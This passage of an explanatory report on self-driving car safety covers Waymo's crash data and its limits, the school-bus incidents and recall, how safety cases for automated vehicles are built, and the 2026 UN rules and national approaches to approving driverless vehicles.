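The average human driver is also an easy standard in some respects, since the average includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Waymo writes that it cannot make a similar comparison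 with sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It also lacks the human data to adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

Some robotaxis drive empty between passengers, so they carry fewer people who could be injured. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that they deployed 95% less often than airbags in human-driven cars.

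Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, notes that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads. The comparison allows for this by using human crashes from the same areas, but its results apply only to those areas and do not cover snow, rural roads or the freeways from which California barred Waymo in November 2026. Quartz also overstates how closely the human drivers are matched, describing them as travelling "identical routes during the same timeframe". Waymo matches areas using annual average traffic, not individual trips.

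The data also leave out harm that involves no contact with a robotaxi. The comparison would include a car running into a stopped robotaxi, but not a collision that the stopped robotaxi caused between two other cars. Waymo excludes such collisions for consistency with police data, which do not count vehicles that nothing hit. No crash rate would include delays to emergency vehicles, such as the ambulance that a stalled Waymo held up for 40 minutes during the San Francisco power cut.

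### What the miles say about deaths

Waymo's total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that does not by itself meet their test. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, so its totals do not show how many of the three crashes were fatal. If none were, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate would be 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about the same as the national death rate Kalra and Paddock used. If all three were, its measured rate would be 1.1 and the upper limit nearly 2.9.

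The national figure is only a rough guide here, because it counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes and includes freeways and country roads. Waymo has published separate human rates for fatal crashes but does not yet compare its own rate with them. It acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

The large reduction in serious injuries is still a reason to expect fewer deaths. So is the absence of a human driver who might be drunk, distracted or deliberately speeding, since these are leading causes of fatal crashes. But this expectation assumes that fatal crashes fall along with serious ones, because Waymo's cars have not driven enough miles to establish their death rate directly.

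### Other operators

Few other companies provide enough data for a similar comparison. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, praised Waymo's openness and hoped that "other companies developing and deploying automated driving systems follow suit".

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types because mileage data are lacking. It uses reports on driverless operation from 2021 to 2024 from every US operator required to file them. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for automated systems than for human drivers, for instance, the systems may be relatively good at intersections. The comparison does not measure how often they crash. A company with 10 intersection crashes out of 100 has a lower share than one with 4 out of 20, but it has had more of them, and we can't tell which company is safer without knowing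 how many miles each drove. The paper finds that its results agree in direction with Waymo's crash rates for intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools, supported by three videos. NHTSA estimates that there are about 1,000 of these vehicles and lists no crashes or injuries related to the claim. It opened a review in October to decide whether to investigate. The videos can show that speeding happened but not how often, and the absence of reported crashes is little evidence of safety without the number of miles driven.

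### The school buses

Waymo's best-documented failure involves school buses. The first incident that Waymo later traced to its August 2025 software happened on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. NHTSA began investigating in October after a media report that a Waymo in Atlanta had driven around the front of a school bus and along its side, close to children getting off. Because Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week, the agency reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before.

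On October 30, a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. The fix reached the cars between November 5 and 17. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at the start and end of the day until it could be sure the cars would obey the law.

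The district had documented 19 incidents by then. In one, a Waymo drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was "still in the road", according to the district's letter, quoted in WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Waymo decided on December 2 to issue a recall and filed it on December 10. In its report, Waymo argued that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working while the cars passed the buses. That lowers the chance of hitting a child, but the law requires drivers to stop because a child can step out from behind a bus too suddenly for anyone to react.

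The incidents continued. The Austin incident involving a remote worker's wrong answer happened on January 12, 2026. According to the NTSB, the Waymo had been the first vehicle to stop. Four other vehicles passed the bus before the Waymo did, and another passed after it. Two days later, a Waymo passed a bus on a route for children with special needs.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the recall fix. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report.

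The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, even though most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix lasted almost a year. If there were 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the nine months of school that followed, the monthly rate would have fallen by two-thirds. NHTSA keeps its total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate the real rates. Later incidents may also have had other causes, such as the remote worker's answer.

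Waymo says it has received no citations since March. At the pace of the seven weeks before mid-November 2025, when it received 12, it would have received more than 30 in the school weeks between March and the opening of the query. If the police and school districts were still watching as closely, the drop is strong evidence of improvement. But a citation requires someone to record the incident and act on it, and Waymo did not say in its statement how many buses its cars passed without being cited. If both Waymo and NHTSA are right, many of the later incidents may have happened between November and March, when the company had already declared the problem fixed.

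### How both can be true

A fleet can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still repeat the same dangerous mistake, because an average crash rate weights each situation by how often it occurs. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, illegally passes one in 50, and injures a child in one of every 1,000 such passes. That adds one injury crash per 500 million miles, or 0.002 per million. Waymo's overall rate is 0.67 per million, so the increase would be too small to notice.

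An average crash rate also doesn't show whether a particular crash was avoidable. According to NHTSA, in January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. In a crash table, this is one pedestrian injury. Investigators want to know whether the car should have been going more slowly on a street with children and a crossing guard, and they can't determine that from a low crash rate elsewhere.

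Good performance elsewhere is a weak excuse for a repeated mistake. Waymo can fix how its cars respond to buses without making them worse at avoiding crashes at intersections. If it doesn't, the number of incidents will grow with the fleet.

Specific failures are also much easier to test for than deaths. By the same formula, if the cars encountered 3,000 stopped school buses without a violation, that would show with 95% confidence that they illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000. If the cars encounter a stopped bus every 10,000 miles, the test would take 30 million miles, or about two months of driving at Waymo's recent pace while school is in session. The test would have to include the remote staff as well as the software, since a wrong answer from them can also send a car past a bus.

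## How is the evidence combined, and who judges it?

Road records, failure rates, perception tests and security checks each cover part of a vehicle's behaviour. For example, a driverless car can respond correctly to 3,000 stopped school buses and still have a backup computer that nobody has tested in the rain. Manufacturers increasingly combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, but governments disagree about who should check it and when.

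### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the backup computer takes over within 0.2 seconds". Evidence, such as test results, establishes relevant facts. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

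The argument linking the evidence to the claim is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. For example, 3,000 laboratory tests in which a backup computer takes over promptly support a claim about cars in traffic only if the tests reproduce the ways computers fail on the road. A good safety case states this assumption so that others can challenge it.

Most claims about a whole vehicle are too broad for a single test, so engineers split them into smaller ones. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) describes a method that keeps splitting claims by hazard, scenario or operating mode until evidence can support each one directly. The method is for cars that take instructions from users, so it focuses on showing that the car refuses dangerous instructions and carries out safe ones.

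### A safety case for one emergency

The claim "the vehicle stops safely if its main computer fails in heavy rain" is too vague to test. Engineers might narrow it to "the backup computer stops the car before it hits a stationary obstacle in its lane". They would then need a separate claim about traffic hitting the car from behind.

The car travels at 15 m/s (34 mph) and, as in the earlier heavy-rain example, needs 34.1 metres to stop, including a delay of 0.2 seconds before the brakes act. The safety case could have four branches:

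| Branch | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The backup takes over when the main computer fails | Takeover tests, analysis of shared causes of failure |
| Uncertainty | The car drives slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see | Detection ranges and miss rates measured in heavy rain |
| Security | Nobody can forge, block or delay the brake command | Simulated attacks, message timings |
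| Recorded decision | The log shows what each computer detected and did | Power-cut tests, checks for tampering |

For the hardware branch, suppose the main computer fails once in 100,000 hours. Engineers switch it off 3,000 times on a test rig, and the backup takes over every time. This gives 95% confidence that the backup fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. Multiplying the two rates gives less than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which meets the ASIL D target.

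But the engineers tested only a clean switch-off. If 1% of real failures come from something that disables both computers, such as rainwater in a shared connector, the car loses both at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times the limit. The 3,000 tests would not reveal this, so the hardware branch also needs an analysis of shared causes.

The recorded-decision branch does not help the car stop. It lets engineers check after real emergencies whether the other three claims were true.

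### How one branch can undermine another

Suppose a fault corrupts the main computer's calculations before the computer fails completely. Rain has cut the distance at which the car can detect obstacles to 25 metres, but the uncertainty monitor, which runs on the same computer, estimates 80 metres. The car should slow to 12.5 m/s (28 mph) but continues at 15 m/s. When the main computer stops, the backup takes over on time, detects an obstacle 25 metres ahead and brakes correctly, but the car still hits the obstacle at 7 m/s (16 mph).

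The evidence for both branches could be sound. The backup took over, and the monitor may have been accurate in every test on a healthy computer. The safety case failed because nobody had tested the monitor on a faulty computer. Engineers could run a second monitor on the backup computer and have the car use the lower of the two estimates.

Security measures can use up the stopping margin. Kukkala and colleagues reported that setting up shared keys took about a quarter of a second. If the backup has to do this before the brakes will accept its commands, the car travels another 3.75 metres and needs 37.9 metres to stop. The backup should therefore have its keys ready before it has to take over, and engineers should measure the takeover time with every security check switched on.

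The log's reliability also depends on security. Suppose the backup took 0.9 seconds to act, but someone changes the log to 0.2. Engineers would conclude that the assumed delay was right, when the car had travelled 10.5 metres farther before braking. An explanation based on that log would be wrong even if it fitted the recorded data. One defence is to include a hash of the previous entry in each new one and sign the result, so that an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored after it. This does not help if the computer recorded a corrupted value, because the signature on that value would still be valid.

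Dependence also affects how much confidence an assessor can have in the whole case. If the assessor is 99% sure of each of the four branches, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 4%, however the branches are related. But each 99% must already allow for problems in the other branches. For example, the claim about the monitor is that it works on a failing computer, and a monitor that is 99% likely to work on a healthy computer may be much less likely to work on a failing one.

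### SACE, AMLAS and UL 4600

Engineers can structure a safety case using the reusable argument patterns in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). In its eight-stage process, engineers first define where and how the system will operate, identify hazardous scenarios, and specify how the system must behave to be safe. They then turn this into detailed requirements, justify the design, manage possible failures, plan for operation outside the intended conditions, and verify the result. Version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage.

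SACE splits the top claim into two parts, one for operation within the intended conditions and one for operation outside them. In the example, a company might exclude heavy rain from its operational design domain, but a cloudburst can still begin during a trip. The claim about stopping would then move to the second part, and the company would also have to show that the car recognises when the rain has become too heavy.

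The patterns also mark points that need their own supporting argument. For instance, engineers who show that the car handles every hazard on a list must also justify their confidence that the list is complete.

SACE covers work on a single system before it enters service, so it would be of limited help with a problem like the San Francisco power cut, where many cars overloaded the same remote staff. It also depends on someone having already decided what "sufficiently safe" means.

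For components that use machine learning, SACE refers engineers to another York guide, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems). AMLAS covers the component's safety requirements, training data, model training, verification and integration into the larger system. In the example, engineers could use it to argue that the obstacle detector's training and test images represent heavy rain well enough.

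UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, lists topics that a safety case for an autonomous product must address, including many easily forgotten hazards. It requires independent assessment but does not specify how safe the product must be.

*Mind the Gaps* (2020), by Burton, Habli and colleagues, describes three problems that are hard to solve with a better-structured argument. Engineers cannot fully specify what an autonomous system should do in a complex environment. When the system causes harm, it may be unclear who is morally responsible, and victims may struggle to get compensation. Although a safety case can record who accepted each risk, it cannot settle who should pay for the harm.

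### The rules adopted in June 2026

On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules with largely the same technical content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the difference. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, including Japan, South Korea and EU members, and it binds those that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a broader group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether and how to put it into national law.

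According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. However, the United Nations notice allows six months for objections, so Regulation 185 cannot take effect before late January 2027.

Both sets of rules have four main parts:

- The manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning a set of procedures for managing risk throughout the vehicle's life. Auditors check it.
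- The manufacturer has to show that its test environments, including simulators, are realistic enough for their results to count as evidence.
- The manufacturer must present a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence.
- After the vehicles enter service, the manufacturer must monitor their performance and report serious events.

The text of Regulation 185 consists of an April proposal and a set of June amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The amendments changed the provisions on fallbacks and data recording, among others.

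The rules set few numerical thresholds for how safely a vehicle must drive. A co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" (minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The general standard requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

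Some requirements in the January draft were absolute. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and technology companies in the United States, objected to a rule that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". It argued that no system could guarantee this, because sensors can be blocked and braking has limits. It also complained that manufacturers had to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without being told how many scenarios would be enough.

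The draft was more definite about which incidents to report. Its triggers included a person needing medical attention and a vehicle needing a tow. The Alliance warned that medical attention could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy, and that minor sensor damage could require a tow.

### How safe is a competent and careful driver?

Whether a vehicle passes can depend on which drivers it is compared with. Suppose average drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, careful and competent drivers have two, and a robotaxi fleet has three. The fleet is safer than the average driver but fails the UN standard. In practice, the figure for careful drivers is the hardest to find, for the same reason that Waymo cannot compare its cars with sober drivers.

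Proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lets manufacturers choose how to define a competent and careful driver. They have to explain their definition, but the guidance does not presume that any one approach is better. A company could compare its cars with a model of a good driver or test for particular behaviours, such as giving cyclists enough room.

The UK Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper, proposes the same standard for authorising self-driving vehicles. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. The department rejects a higher standard partly because nobody has defined a measurable one. That is a weak reason on its own, since people in the department's research workshops found "careful and competent" ambiguous too. But the department also makes a sound argument that the phrase already sets a higher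 bar than the average driver, who may be tired, distracted or drunk.

Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to make such rules more concrete. Regulators could give manufacturers specific metrics and checklists, or they could define terms such as "safety" and "risk" more precisely. China is moving towards the first approach. Its planned mandatory standard covers the core of the global rules and adds standardised test scenarios (Beijing Daily, 2026). The scenarios make results easier to compare, but companies could tune their cars to them and neglect other situations.

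### Approval before sale, or checks afterwards

Under Regulation 185, an approval authority reviews the safety case before the manufacturer can sell the vehicle. Other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval, so a weak review in one country can affect road safety in many. According to the same GlobalAutoRegs minutes, Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also covered authorities that only receive an approval from abroad, and the UK replied that they covered only those granting one.

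In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet every applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes a driverless example. On September 3, 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. The cars have no conventional steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified them as meeting all applicable standards.

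NHTSA opened an audit query the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, to examine the process and technical data behind the certification. The query is not a finding that Tesla broke a rule. A manufacturer might argue that some standards are not "applicable" to its vehicle, such as a rule about brake pedals for a car without one, and the agency is looking at how far Tesla relied on such decisions. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes the agency's earlier study of how 81 of its standards apply to unconventional designs.

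Even a flawless certification would not show that the Cybercab drives safely, because no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. A Cybercab could meet every standard for its brakes and seat belts and still have software that fails to recognise a school bus. To get approval under Regulation 185, Tesla would have to make a case that the driving system itself is safe.

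The Alliance supported the global rules but opposes a review of this kind in the United States. It argues that NHTSA has no legal power to require approval before sale, that reviews would delay technology that could save lives, and that the agency should focus on vehicles already in service. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to start adopting some or all of a new global regulation, but can decline if they explain why in writing. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and may include a chapter on the safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the comment period runs until July 31, 2027.

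Delaying a new system does harm if it is much safer than human drivers. But under self-certification, the public may already be riding in a vehicle when the regulator first examines the evidence. That is a strong reason to review the safety case for a new design with no steering wheel before it carries passengers.

Neither approach deals fully with updates. Waymo's school-bus fault was introduced in software released long after its cars began carrying passengers, so a review before launch could not have found it. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how manufacturers train, test and change their AI models, so that each model update would not need a new approval. This would let companies fix faults quickly, but an update could still be faulty even if the process behind it was good.

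Under Britain's plans, a vehicle will need both type approval for its technical safety and a separate authorisation to drive itself on British roads. A regulator will then monitor it in use and be able to impose sanctions.

### Confirmation bias

The engineer Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. They may stop once the argument looks complete instead of searching for ways it could be wrong.

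The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft is the best-known example. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the work had suffered because many people assumed the Nimrod was safe after decades of flying. BAE had left over 40% of the hazards open. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

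One reply to this criticism is to write counter-arguments into the case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to driverless cars. The method requires engineers to look for reasons a claim might be false and to resolve or accept each one. In the example of the failing computer, someone might object that the 3,000 tests did not include a computer that keeps running with corrupted data. The engineers would then have to test that failure or limit their claim.

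Independent review is another safeguard, but it was inadequate in the Nimrod case. Haddon-Cave found that the independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, had not properly checked BAE's work before supporting it. According to the Alliance, the January draft of the global rules required independent review but did not specify the reviewers' qualifications or whether they had to come from outside the company. The Alliance asked for the rules to allow internal reviewers if they were organisationally separate. That would protect trade secrets, but a reviewer whose employer needs the product to launch may find it harder to object.

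Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and rename them "risk cases". His Nimrod inquiry is good evidence that a bad safety case can hide a danger, but a single disaster cannot show how often safety cases prevent disasters.

### Evidence chosen by the manufacturer

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to an earlier EU draft because it thought regulators should set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers should prove they meet it. A company that chooses its own comparison, test scenarios and supporting data can leave out unfavourable results without stating anything false.

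Authorities can run their own tests. For the failing computer, an assessor could feed the monitor a false visibility estimate on a wet test track and then cut the main computer's power without telling the engineers when. Under the January draft, however, each country could decide whether to run such tests.

In-service reporting provides evidence that a manufacturer did not choose in advance, but it still matters which events are reported. In April 2026, SAE pointed out that the rules did not require a report when a car reached a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A car that stopped in a fast lane in heavy rain could therefore count as a success if nobody hit it. The long stoppages in Wuhan and San Francisco show that this omission is serious. The European Commission has also proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, which GlobalAutoRegs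 lists among amendments for the next phase.

The Commission has also looked for warning signs that appear before anyone gets hurt. In a set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883. This means that a random crash would score as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The result is useful, but recognising a crash that is already developing is easier than predicting that a fleet will have more crashes next year.

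Reports also depend on the company's honesty. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and later paid a $1.5 million penalty. Outsiders can supply missing information, as the Austin school district did with Waymo's school-bus incidents.

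### Do assessors have the skill?

The Alliance claims that no country can currently assess safety cases in the depth the global rules require. It has an interest in saying so, because its members would prefer to certify their own vehicles. But some of its complaints are specific. For example, the draft did not clearly state what qualifications auditors need, and assessors would need considerable expertise to judge whether a simulator is realistic.

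Governments that support the rules have found problems too. In September 2026 the UK reported that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions had no matching requirement. Japan raised concerns about end-to-end driving systems, whose failures investigators may be unable to reproduce.

The countries involved have started to respond. A workshop on implementing the rules first met on October 15, and in November the drafters submitted a guidance document intended to help authorities apply them consistently, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In Britain, the vehicle approval agency has worked with the driving test agency to define the behaviours an automated vehicle should demonstrate.

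Better guidance should help, but assessors also need the power to say no and enough time to examine the evidence. Because Regulation 185 is not yet in force, no authority has granted or refused an approval under it.
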